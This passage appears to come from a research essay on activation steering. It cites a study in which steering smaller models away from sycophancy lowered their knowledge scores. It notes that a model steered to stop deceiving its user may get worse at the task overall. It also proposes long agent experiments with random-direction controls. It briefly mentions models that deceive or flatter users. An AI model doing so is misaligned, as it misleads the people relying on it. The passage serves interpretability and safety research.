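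Steering a model along a direction in its activations can have side effects. *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that steering smaller models away from traits such as sycophancy while they wrote their answers could lower their scores on a general knowledge test. A model that stops deceiving its user after being steered may therefore have become worse at the task as a whole.

Few experiments test a labelled direction throughout a task with hundreds of tool calls. An agent might work around an edit after a few steps, as the Sokoban agent often did once the edits stopped, or a slightly worse decision early on might cause later steps to fail. To find out which happens, researchers would have to keep the edit in place for the whole task, compare it with edits of the same size in random directions, and check whether the agent still completes the task.
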